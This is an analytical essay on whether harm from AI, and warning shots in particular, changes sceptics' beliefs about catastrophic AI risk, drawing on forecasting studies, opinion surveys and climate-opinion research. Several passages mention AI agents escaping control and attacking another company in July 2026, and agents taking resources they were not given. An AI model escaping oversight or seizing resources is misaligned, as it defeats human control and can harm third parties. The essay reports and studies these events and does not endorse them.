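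That finding would multiply the sceptics' odds by about ten, just as in the example of the escaped AI, but the median concerned participant would stay at 25%. Some in that group thought the finding would mean that danger was closer, while others found it reassuring that evaluators would have caught it in time. So the advocate in the example, who jumps from 20% to 71%, reacts more strongly than most of the real people in the study.

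The concerned group's median estimate for the question about the two disasters rose to 37% when they had about ten minutes to consider it, but fell to 17%, below where they had started, when they had about an hour. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Perhaps some of them reasoned that such a clear warning would lead the world to protect itself. People who worry about AI do not agree on whether warning shots would be good news or bad.

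Each group would also be swayed by people like themselves. The sceptics would move their estimate to 1% if superforecasters changed their minds, but would not move it at all if alignment researchers did. Rosenberg and colleagues think this reflects trust more than following the crowd. If people whose judgement you respect have changed their minds, they have probably seen something that would persuade you too.

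Some of these events have since happened. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the study's list. The sceptics had thought this more likely than the concerned group did, and had said in advance that it would hardly change their estimate. Scott Aaronson complains of colleagues who drop their conditions once AI meets them, but these sceptics never made mathematics a condition.

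The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 comes closer to what would have changed the sceptics' minds, because hacking is on the study's list of power-seeking behaviour. But in the question about evaluators, the evaluators had to establish all three abilities under realistic conditions, and a single escape doesn't show that much. No known AI disaster has had a death toll near those in the table.

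People's forecasts of their own reactions may be wrong. The concerned group mostly expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three members lowered theirs that same spring because of the attention AI was getting from politicians and the public. A sceptic who predicted a calm move to 1% after 100,000 deaths might react very differently if those deaths occurred.

A sceptic could give a low estimate and still treat the risk as a priority. One said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". The two groups were also much closer about the next thousand years, over which the median sceptic saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad, against 40% for the concerned group. They disagreed mainly about timing. The concerned group's median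 date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding what happens was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics who expect humans to stay in control for four more centuries have good reason to wait for evidence.

### What waiting assumes

Sceptics who favour waiting expect warning signs to come before any catastrophe. *AI Risks* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023) cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who holds that we will see existential dangers coming and have time to change course. Safety advocates reply that waiting works only if a smaller harm comes first and leaves enough time to act.

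Suppose protection against an AI catastrophe costs 1 unit whenever society buys it, and works if it is in place in time. The catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe without protection, and *s* is the chance of getting a useful warning before it, the expected loss from waiting is roughly 1,000 × *p* × (1 − *s*). Waiting is better if this is less than 1, the cost of protecting now.

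For a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1%, the figure is never more than 1, so waiting is reasonable even if a useful warning is unlikely. At 1%, waiting is reasonable only if the chance of a useful warning is above 90%, and at 20%, only if it is above 99.5%. A sceptic who moves from 0.1% to 1% after one incident may therefore still think catastrophe very unlikely, yet no longer have a case for waiting unless a useful warning is almost certain.

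The figure of 1,000 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If extinction costs a million units, even the sceptic at 0.1% needs to be 99.9% sure of a warning to justify waiting. Sceptics can fairly object that anyone could justify any expense this way by describing a bad enough disaster. They can also object that early protection may not work, because nobody yet knows what the danger will look like, and a rule written for the wrong danger costs money and protects no one. The resilience that Kapoor and colleagues recommend is attractive partly because measures such as reliable backups and well-defended hospital computers are worth having whether the attacker is a superintelligence or a human.

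Events in 2026 support both sides. The July escape showed that smaller harms can come before a catastrophe, as Brooks expected. But the time available to act on a warning is probably shrinking. Williams notes that the length of software task that leading AI systems can complete has doubled every three to four months since 2024. Congress took about eight months to pass its drug law after the sulfanilamide deaths, even with a bill already drafted. At the current rate, AI would be handling tasks four to six times as long after that much time.

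### Counting false alarms

Sceptics often cite past scares as a reason to wait. One sceptic in the forecasting study accused the concerned group of gaming out "doom-loop scenarios" with like-minded people, and pointed readers to Y2K, the fear that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Very little went wrong, but programmers had spent years correcting the fault, so the alarm may have been false or the repairs may have worked. Any warning that people acted on is hard to judge for the same reason.

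In *Late lessons from early warnings*, a report the European Environment Agency published in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that other writers had presented as false alarms, mostly about health and the environment. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted as a precaution and the action had turned out to be unnecessary. Only four cases met that test. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists had not yet settled the question, and in some, no government had acted on the warning.

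The four were the American swine flu campaign of 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiating food, and a scare about a maize disease. They did harm. The swine flu campaign vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came, and some of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder.

Only four of the 88 cases, under 5%, proved to be genuine false alarms. The researchers drew the cases from a list of alleged false alarms, many of them put forward by critics of regulation, rather than from a list of all warnings. Such a list should contain many genuine false alarms. The low figure therefore shows that people who complain of needless scares often pick bad examples, which weakens the argument from false alarms, but it does not show that 95% of warnings are right.

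The definition also excluded the cases that most resemble the AI debate. If someone predicts a catastrophe, governments ignore the prediction and nothing happens, a sceptic would call that a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner would not, because nobody regulated anything. Prophecies of the end of the world mostly fall into this class. Every one whose date has passed was wrong, but nobody would have survived to record one that was right. So the review weakens the sceptics' claim that precaution usually turns out to be a waste, but it does not challenge Williams's starting point, that predictions of sudden, total transformation have a dismal record. Advocates still need evidence specific to AI to overcome that record.

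### Harms that are already here

Other critics would not accept the terms of this argument, because they object to the focus on distant AI risks. They think the important harms are the ones companies and governments are causing now.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) goes as far as denying that the term refers to any coherent set of technologies, present or future. She traces it to a 1956 grant proposal for a summer project, and examines how people have since used the idea to decide where money goes. If she is right, the question put to the forecasters makes little sense, because it treats the programs that write essays, recognise faces and sort job applications as early versions of one thing that might later kill us. An accident with one of them would not be evidence about the others, let alone about a superintelligence.

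Timnit Gebru, who lost her post as co-leader of Google's AI ethics team after pointing out the risks of ever-larger language models, takes a similar view. When the open letter of March 2023 demanded a pause in AI development, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues replied that the harms of AI are real and present, and come from what people and companies choose to do with automated systems. They named the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power.

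Schneier and Sanders call this camp the reformers and largely side with it. Their examples of present harms include policing software that repeats racial bias, hiring systems that mark down women's CVs, and badly paid contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI. They also explain how talk of catastrophe can serve companies. A story about a godlike machine makes a product sound powerful. Large AI companies have also asked for regulation against dangerous uses, and rules that are expensive to follow would burden start-ups more than large companies.

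These suspicions are reasonable when the person warning us runs an AI company. They fit Hinton and Bengio less well, since both support a ban on superintelligence that would wreck the biggest companies' plans. A company's motive for repeating a claim also doesn't make the claim false. Air pollution damages lungs, even though tobacco companies would have profited from a scare about it.

The University of Zurich's study of public attitudes found no evidence for the charge that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Schneier and Sanders themselves say a civilisation is big enough to deal with more than one problem at once. Refusing to discuss future AI may also have a political downside. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has largely declined to engage seriously with the technology and has ceded the debate to the right. The reformers are only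 part of the left, but if they stay out of discussions about advanced AI, the companies they distrust will have more say in those discussions.

The incidents of 2026 did not change these critics' minds. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026), Amber Sinha complains that safety concerns "completely hijacked" the discussion of AI that September. Sinha blames the Hugging Face incident and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha argues that both the panic about rogue machines and the hype about miraculous ones rest on broken metaphors, which misdirect public concern and derail policy. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi had made a similar argument that May in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They trace the debate to 1990s science fiction and call it a scandal that the dream of superintelligence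 still shapes the discussion.

This group is evidence against the claim that people come to fear future AI once it has hurt them or people like them. Schneier and Sanders observe that many of the group's leaders are women, people of colour or LGBTQ people, and that first-hand experience of harm from algorithms often motivates them. That experience has led them to campaign against biased software and exploitative companies, but many of them remain among the firmest opponents of talk about extinction.

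## Why the early warnings were dismissed

Advocates have been warning about AI catastrophe for more than twenty years, and for most of that time AI had hurt hardly anyone. If sceptics learn about danger only from harm, the lack of harm could by itself explain why so few of them listened. But the critics gave reasons at the time, and many of those reasons would still have applied after an accident.

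### Three warnings and the replies they got

Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first to write at length about the danger from AI. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) pointed out that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so anyone who destroys it will probably do so by mistake. He also explained why people would ignore warnings like his, before many people had heard one. He described errors of judgement that make people neglect such dangers, including relying on examples that come easily to mind.

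The economist Robin Hanson took Yudkowsky seriously enough to debate him in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. They argued about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky thought one system might soon become far more capable than all the others. Hanson expected many groups to share in the progress, as they had with earlier technologies. Their disagreement was about how innovation works, so an AI accident in 2008 would not have shown who was right.

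Other readers objected to Yudkowsky himself. When users of the website MetaFilter discussed *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* in October 2017, one warned the others that "this is the egregious Eliezer Yudkowsky speaking".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more academic form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought it somewhat likely that machines would surpass people this century, but said his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Most of the book is about what would happen after machines surpassed people.

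The best-known reply to such warnings came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to Baidu, the Chinese search company. In Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots*, which Robohub listed on 27 February 2015, Ng said he didn't work on preventing evil AI "for the same reason that I don't work on combating overpopulation" on Mars. People might one day die of pollution there, he said, but nobody could do anything useful about it now. He thought evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away.

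Ng pointed to translation programs, which by 2015 had been trained on far more matching English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction as much. He inferred that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". This was reasonable at the time, but Ng was answering a claim about timing that Bostrom had not made.

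In the same interview Ng said he was more worried that smart machines might displace workers in all kinds of fields, much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that Ng repeated both the Mars comparison and the warning about jobs on 9 March 2016, the day AlphaGo won its first game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. AI had put very few people out of work by then. So Ng was willing to believe in a serious harm before it happened, as long as he could see how existing software would lead to it.

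In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, so critics could no longer say that the people worried about AI knew nothing about it. But as Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recounts, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too, which gave critics a new reason to suspect that talk of extinction was advertising.

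Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a 2015 blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI did not exist until that December, so he had no AI product to promote. But he then spent the next decade trying to build what he had warned about, which gives people some reason to doubt that his fear was sincere.

### What 342 people said

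Famous critics may not be typical of everyone who rejected the Statement. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a 2023 Rethink Priorities study, surveyed 1,101 American adults, recruited online, about whether they agreed with the Statement and why. The researchers then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. Some people gave several reasons, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%. The last column is an inference from the answers, not a finding of the study.

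| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% | A case for ranking AI beside war or climate change |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | A believable account of how it could |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | An accident, or a much more capable AI |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% | An AI that escapes control, whether or not it hurts anyone |
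| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | Evidence that the harms outweigh them |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% | A capability demonstration |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | A warning from somebody they respect |

One respondent came close to saying that only harm changes minds. This person thought AI was doing more good than harm, but added, "If it becomes more harmful in the future, that answer would likely change." Most of those who said "not yet", though, were talking about what AI could do. One could not get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to transcribe text messages reliably, and concluded that we were nowhere near dangerous AI. Another, who had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, observed that we were all still here 39 years later.

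The people with other priorities are harder to classify. Many of them named climate change, which was already doing damage, and some said AI mattered less because its harm wasn't "actively happening". But many others named nuclear war, and no nuclear weapon has killed anyone in war since 1945. They evidently didn't need a recent disaster to take that risk seriously, perhaps because they had heard about it all their lives from governments as well as campaigners.

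On the broadest count, the absence of harm could explain the answers of about 50% of the respondents. That is the share who gave "other priorities" or "not yet" as a reason, after subtracting the 7.9% who gave both (36 + 21.6 − 7.9), and it includes people who worry about nuclear war. Counting only "not yet" gives 22%, and even that includes people who were waiting for more capable AI and not for a disaster.

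The wording of the Statement probably inflated the largest group. It puts AI next to pandemics and nuclear war, and many respondents objected to that comparison more than to the idea that AI is dangerous. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. Rethink Priorities notes that such people might still support action on AI. Younger respondents gave other priorities as a reason more often than older ones (43% against 28%), though the researchers found this only after searching for differences between groups. They did not weight the sample to match the population, and warn that people may not know the real reasons for their opinions. For example, someone who dislikes the people giving a warning might easily write that climate change is more urgent.

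### Experts who didn't know the arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested advocates' common suspicion that sceptical experts have never studied the case for concern. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Of these, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19% therefore agreed with both statements.

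Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21% knew much about instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI with almost any goal would avoid being shut down. The better people knew the term, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in people's answers.

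The gap was larger for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew the term, 15% thought we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but the cause could run the other way, since people who think a subject is silly seldom learn its technical terms. A person's job could also explain both the knowledge and the worry. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and most came from the fellowship programme that supported Field's study. They learned the vocabulary at work, and many presumably took the work because they were worried. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.6 and academics averaged 3.3. A small group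 that differs so much from everyone else could produce a good part of the weak correlation between knowledge and worry.

The most worried respondents in the survey were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could argue, on equally good evidence, that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works.

An experiment can separate these explanations better than a correlation can, and Field included a small one. Respondents read one of three warnings about technology or, for comparison, a news story about AI that did not mention extinction. Their views barely changed, whichever text they read. But only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Respondents also spent only a few minutes reading, whereas the Harvard audience changed their views after an hour of talk and questions.

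Some people who knew the arguments well still thought them weak. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* describes his view that the older arguments rely on fuzzy concepts such as "optimisation power" and on toy thought experiments. They also tend to assume that a single system will suddenly leap ahead, which he thought was far from clear. He also criticised the sceptics, very few of whom had written down, point by point, where they thought the mistakes were. Vague arguments are hard to refute, which may be one reason so many critics joked about Mars instead of offering a rebuttal.

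### February 2020

Many rationalists believe they saw the COVID-19 pandemic coming before officials did. If critics had ignored their warnings about AI mainly because rationalists lacked a track record, their success in predicting the pandemic should have led critics to take them more seriously.

*Seeing the Smoke* (Falkovich, 2020), posted on 28 February, was the best-known warning about Covid-19 on LessWrong. Its title refers to the smoky room experiment, and it told readers that it was acceptable to worry even when everyone around them looked calm. In the comments, one reader called the outbreak partly a test run for a real existential risk. Forecasts on Metaculus at the time put the chance that the virus would spread to billions of people at 19%, and the reader expected to face similar odds of an AI catastrophe or a nuclear war one day.

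By then, officials were saying much the same as Falkovich. Yarrow, in *Did LessWrong call Covid-19 early?*, compared the forum's posts with the news and called the rationalists' story about themselves a myth:

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–26 January | In a poll, 37% of Americans are very concerned about the virus spreading in the United States |
| 2 February | The New York Times reports that many leading experts expect a pandemic |
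| 25 February | The main US public health agency warns that disruption to daily life may be severe, and San Francisco declares an emergency |
| 26 February | Canada's health minister advises people to stockpile food and medicine |
| 28 February | *Seeing the Smoke* appears on LessWrong |
| 11 March | The World Health Organization declares a pandemic |

A LessWrong member who later reread that month's New York Times coverage also found that Falkovich's post roughly matched it. Scientists had been earlier still. Windows on Theory's *Experts shmexperts* (2020) notes that on 25 January researchers at Imperial College London estimated that each infected person would infect 2.6 others. If nothing slowed the virus, one case would lead to about 14,000 new ones in the tenth round of infection (2.6¹⁰).

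Some rationalists acted before they wrote, so the dates of forum posts don't settle the matter. Several in Silicon Valley were stocking up and cancelling large gatherings by early February. Falkovich sold a tenth of his shares on 17 February, before most of the stock market's fall. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Concerning the recent Wuhan coronavirus outbreak* gave the outbreak a more than 2% chance of killing over 50 million people within a year. It did not kill that many, which is compatible with a forecast of a little over 2%. Meanwhile, parts of the press were mocking people who worried. Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* cites a tweet in which the news site Vox asked whether this would be a deadly pandemic and answered "No".

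So the rationalists were probably ahead of many journalists, about level with officials by late February and behind the specialists. They also made mistakes. The first LessWrong post on the virus recommended vitamins, and several readers commenting on Falkovich's post predicted that the panic would do more harm than the disease. Gregory Lewis, who researches biological risks and was active in effective altruism, said in an April 2020 interview that many effective altruists had been "comfortably ahead of the curve", but he also complained of a "miasma of obnoxious stupidity" in their discussions. He said that amateurs had spent their time rediscovering things found in epidemiology textbooks, and that some of those who reached the right answer had done so only by chance.

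Two people did listen to the rationalists more because of the pandemic. Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, later credited them with convincing him that the government had to change its policy. Yarrow is unimpressed, and points out that more than 200 British scientists were publicly demanding tougher measures by 14 March. Cummings may have heard the rationalists first because he happened to read their blogs. Scott Aaronson received an email about the virus from a worried friend on 4 February. In *On “armchair epidemiology”*, he regretted not having acted on such warnings, and said he now had more faith in individuals with good judgement, whether they were virologists or rationalists.

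Aaronson now agrees with Yudkowsky about AI, but he attributes this to the AI advances and escapes of recent years, not the pandemic. There is little sign that the rationalists' record on COVID-19 changed anyone else's mind about AI. That record is modest, and spotting a virus from published case counts takes a different skill from forecasting a technology that nobody has built. The episode is more informative about the public, because harm in one distant city was enough to worry many Americans. More than a third were very concerned in late January, when hardly anyone in the United States had caught the virus.

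### Telling a Cassandra from a crank

Officials have to decide whether to act on a warning before they know whether it will come true. Richard Clarke, a senior White House adviser on terrorism, warned about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001. In *Warnings* (2017), he and R. P. Eddy studied seven disasters that experts had predicted and officials had allowed to happen. They call such experts Cassandras, after the woman in Greek myth who foresaw the future and was never believed. In The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke lists a marine scientist who warned that New Orleans would flood, a seismologist who foresaw the Fukushima nuclear accident and an accountant who saw through Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

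The two men used these cases to build a test called the Cassandra Coefficient. Its four parts cover the warning, the person giving it, the officials who could act on it and the critics. A warning gains credibility if the person giving it is a proven expert who works from data and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm. According to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke also expects real Cassandras to show their data to other experts and challenge them to find the error.

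The test also counts bad reasons for ignoring a warning. One is what Clarke calls first occurrence syndrome, dismissing something because it has never happened before. Others include a danger too large for people to take in, or one that sounds too ridiculous to believe, which Big Think also mentions. Clarke and Eddy therefore treat dismissing a warning for lack of earlier harm as one of many faults in how the audience reasons.

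Clarke and Eddy applied their test to AI and devoted a chapter of their book to Yudkowsky. In an article based on the book, they call him "a divisive figure" and ask whether he is a modern Cassandra, without quite answering. The table applies the four parts of their test to him as of 2017.

| Part of the test | Reasons to heed Yudkowsky | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The person | He had worked on the problem for over a decade, felt responsible for it and debated it in public | He had no standing as an AI scientist and little data |
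| The warning | Nothing like it had happened before, and people found it outlandish | He had no workable solution and expected to fail |
| The officials | Nobody in government was responsible for the problem | Nobody could tell them which safeguard to buy |
| The critics | Many said "not now", and some worked for companies building AI | Others, such as Hanson, had answered him in detail |

Yudkowsky does well on three parts of Clarke's test but badly on expert standing and data, which Clarke insists on. An official using the test in 2017 could have dismissed the warning in good conscience. By 2023, Hinton and Bengio, whose expert standing nobody doubts, were giving a similar warning.

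The test may not be able to separate true warnings from false ones. The reviewer in Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), who picks companies to invest in for a living, applied its 24 criteria to the Madoff case, one of the book's own examples, and the warnings came out as fairly low priority. The book also praises someone who predicted that the bank Citigroup would nearly collapse in 2008, but according to the reviewer, thousands of equally competent people make similar warnings about other companies, and most of them are wrong.

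One problem is that Clarke and Eddy began with disasters and looked for people who had predicted them. Suppose officials receive 1,000 dire warnings, of which 10 are true. Nine of the true ones sound ridiculous at first, but so do 600 of the 990 false ones. If officials select the ridiculous ones, they will have 609 warnings, of which 9 are true. That is about 1.5%, barely better than the 1% they started with. Cranks can also be outlandish, widely ignored and difficult, so these traits do little to identify a Cassandra.

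Past predictions would be a better guide, and the early warners' record is mixed. They took human-level AI seriously when most experts laughed at it. They also expected AI agents to resist control and take resources they hadn't been given, and the agents that escaped from OpenAI in July 2026 fit that expectation. But progress has so far come from several companies advancing more or less together over many years, which is closer to what Hanson expected in 2008. According to Clarke and Eddy, Yudkowsky hoped to program ethics into AI from the start, whereas developers now shape most of a model's behaviour by training it with data and feedback. The early warners' most important prediction, that superintelligence will kill everyone unless somebody solves the problem first, remains untested.

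A commenter on the LessWrong post *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* thinks superintelligence could kill everyone but may be many years off. If today's language models turn out not to lead to it, the commenter says, the AI safety movement could deservedly lose credibility for raising a false alarm while the real danger was still to come.

### The messenger in 2026

By September 2026 AI could do most of the things that Ng had thought far off, and AI agents had attacked another company. Yet people still commonly rejected the warnings because of who gave them. On 5 September The New York Times published an essay by Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, about why the heads of AI companies talk so gloomily about their own products. Ara's *Will AI lead us to extinction?* (2026) is a translated version of it.

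Newport argues that AI leaders picked up the habit of warning about AI from the rationalists. He traces the movement from the teenage Yudkowsky, who at first hoped that superintelligence would save the world, to shared houses around San Francisco where people discussed AI safety and took psychedelics. Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders to their first major investor, and Altman has said that nobody did more than Yudkowsky to speed up artificial general intelligence. This is awkward for safety advocates, because it suggests that early warnings attracted people who wanted to build it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it neglected alignment. Zappable's *Why are AI Researchers Concerned About AI Risk?* quotes Newport as writing that in such circles "it's taken for granted that A.I. capabilities will rapidly accelerate". So when Altman calls his next models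 sobering, he has not necessarily seen anything frightening.

This is a sound point about evidence. If Altman would call the models sobering whatever his researchers had found, his saying so is no evidence of what they found. But the point gives no reason to think the underlying argument is wrong, and it doesn't apply to Hinton or Bengio, who did not learn to worry from the rationalists. Newport also praises the moderation of Jensen Huang, who has few ties to the movement. But Huang runs Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies, so his reassurances need discounting too.

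Three days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) observes that more senior people had given the same warning at least four times since 2023, and that the argument had not obviously changed. Coxon's warning reached more people and came in a different political climate. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then confirmed that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within a decade.

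In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport (2026) took these statements as sincere and was appalled by them. A day later he concluded that the companies' staff are "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably". Other critics dismiss the warnings because they think they are insincere. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the left-wing writer Paris Marx, who calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI products sound impressive.

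The speakers' manner causes a similar problem. Wennerberg accepts that safety researchers sincerely fear extinction, and asks why they struggle to convince others that they do. One reason may be that they discuss the danger calmly, with charts and careful qualifications, when most people who believed in it would be terrified. Protesters from Stop AI have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, and nobody doubts their sincerity, but Wennerberg thinks they seem to have been driven slightly mad. It isn't obvious how an advocate could seem both sincere and sane to the public.

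People who can't judge the technical arguments have little choice but to judge the speakers. In Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, a political editor calls the AI safety debate "quite challenging to make sense of" and looks to its participants' beliefs for help. Rutger Bregman also judged the speakers, but by their forecasts, and came to the opposite conclusion from Newport. Steven Pinker still rejects the predictions of doom, as does Jerry Kaplan, whom Lehmann interviewed in October for *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (2026).

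Newport takes the July attack seriously. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* calls OpenAI's experiments negligent and compares them to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will not crash. He expects more such attacks and wants someone to intervene. Yet he thinks the companies are "many, many key technical innovations away" from superintelligence, if it is possible at all. Visible harm has made him angry with the companies but has not changed his mind about extinction, and his main technical objection is the one Ng made in 2015.

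The absence of harm therefore probably explains more of the public's indifference than of the specialists' disbelief. Many people who ranked AI below climate change might have ranked it higher after an AI disaster. Ng and Newport doubted that existing methods could lead to superintelligence. An accident with those methods wouldn't resolve that doubt, but evidence of what AI can do might. One of Newport's readers objected that the best models had gone from scoring under 2% on a difficult reasoning test in early 2026 to solving it completely by September. Another reader replied that such tests measure knowledge, not intelligence.

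## Whether being harmed by AI makes people fear later risks

Cal Newport is only one writer, and he held firm opinions about technology long before the July attack. If people in general learn about danger by being harmed, then people hurt by AI should become more inclined to believe that worse is coming. Researchers have hardly studied this for AI, but they have studied a similar question about the weather for about two decades.

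### Floods, heat and belief in climate change

If harm teaches people about distant dangers, a family whose house has flooded should believe in climate change more readily than a family on higher ground. This effect should be easier to find for climate change than for AI, because floods are among the harms climate scientists expect more of, while losing a job to a chatbot is a different kind of harm from human extinction.

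In *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (2019), Howe, Marlon and colleagues reviewed 73 papers, 52 of them about only the United States. They found mixed evidence that experiencing unusual weather or its effects changes people's opinions about climate change, and at best a weak effect. The results depend a good deal on how researchers measured experience. Of the 32 papers in which people reported their own experience, 27 (84%) found that those who reported it also tended to believe in climate change or worry about it more.

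The link is much less certain in papers that used weather records. Some found more concern during or just after abnormally hot days, but the effect was small and faded as the weather cooled. The largest, with 348,500 American respondents between 1999 and 2017, found slightly more worry in states and years with higher temperatures. The few papers that tracked changes in opinion over several years mostly found that local temperatures made little or no difference. Howe and colleagues give no average effect for the whole field because the papers measured too many different things.

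People's existing beliefs may explain why self-reports give the stronger result. For example, a storm might hit 100 believers in climate change and 100 doubters equally hard and change nobody's mind. If a pollster then asked whether they had experienced climate change, 60 of the believers and 20 of the doubters might say yes. Believers would make up 75% of those who said yes and only 33% of those who said no. The poll would still show a strong link between reported experience and belief.

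People's existing beliefs about a risk can affect how they remember evidence of it. NASA (2013) describes research by Peter Howe and Anthony Leiserowitz on how Americans remembered recent seasons. People who firmly disbelieved in climate change were worse at remembering a hot summer. Believers did not make a similar error about cold summers, which they reported as accurately as anyone else. But the most determined disbelievers were only 18% of the population, and other studies in the NASA review found that people of all political views noticed unusual weather when it was extreme or lasted long enough.

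To find out whether experience or belief comes first, researchers need to survey the same people more than once, in a panel study. Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2013) did this with a representative sample of Americans in 2008 and 2011 for *The relationship between personal experience and belief*. They found influence in both directions. People who thought they had experienced global warming became more certain that it was happening, and people who were already certain became more likely to think they had experienced it.

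The two effects occurred mainly in different people. Those who were already highly engaged with the issue tended to interpret their experience to fit their beliefs, while the less engaged, about 75% of American adults, tended to learn from it. This is the most encouraging result in the climate research for anyone who expects harm to change minds. But it concerns what people believed they had experienced, and it suggests that harm is most likely to change the minds of people who have given the subject little thought, which excludes sceptics who have argued about AI for years.

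Some climate doubters say the weather persuaded them. Goldenberg (2012) reported on a poll in which 80% of Americans called climate change a serious problem, up from 73% in 2009. Belief and worry had grown fastest among people who tended not to trust scientists on the environment. In follow-up interviews, some of them mentioned record temperatures and drought, but also flooded subway tunnels in New York and melting Arctic ice, which most can only have seen in the news. They were explaining their change of mind in hindsight, so they may have left out other influences.

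A more recent study, *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, compared local heat records with the answers of 1,605 people, who rated on a five-point scale how bad various kinds of weather had been in 2022 relative to earlier years. Each extra day of record heat raised their rating of daytime heat by about 0.008 points. The effect on belief in climate change was too small to distinguish from zero.

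The estimated effect on perceptions of hurricanes was about 70% as large as the effect on perceptions of heat, but too uncertain to rule out chance. This doesn't show that people learned only about heat. It is safer to conclude that a week and a half of broken records barely changed what people thought even about heat, where the lesson is most obvious.

### Using AI, doing an exposed job and suffering harm

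An equivalent test for AI would start with people whom AI has harmed. Most surveys measure something easier, such as whether people use AI, work in an exposed occupation (one with many tasks that AI can do), or expect trouble from it. None of these shows that AI has harmed someone. Translation is among the most exposed occupations, but a translator may use AI every day and earn more than ever. A bus driver who has never used a chatbot may fail to get a flat because a letting agent's software misread his application.

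Expectation is the easiest to follow over time. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report a survey of 3,488 adults that the Pew Research Center carried out in June. For the first time, a majority of people under 30 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Pew had put the same questions to Americans in 2024:

| Age | More concerned than excited, 2024 | 2026 | Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, 2024 | 2026 |
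|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

The third row doesn't fit the explanation suggested by the first, that young people came to fear AI because they saw it taking their jobs. Among people aged 50 to 64, slightly more expected job losses than two years before, yet concern about AI fell by nine points. Perhaps they expect to retire before the losses reach them. That would fit the looser form of the claim, but the survey can't confirm it, because Pew asked about jobs in the whole country over 20 years, not about the respondent's own.

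The question about concern also did not mention catastrophe, so someone who thinks chatbots are ruining school essays and someone who expects a machine takeover would both have chosen "more concerned than excited".

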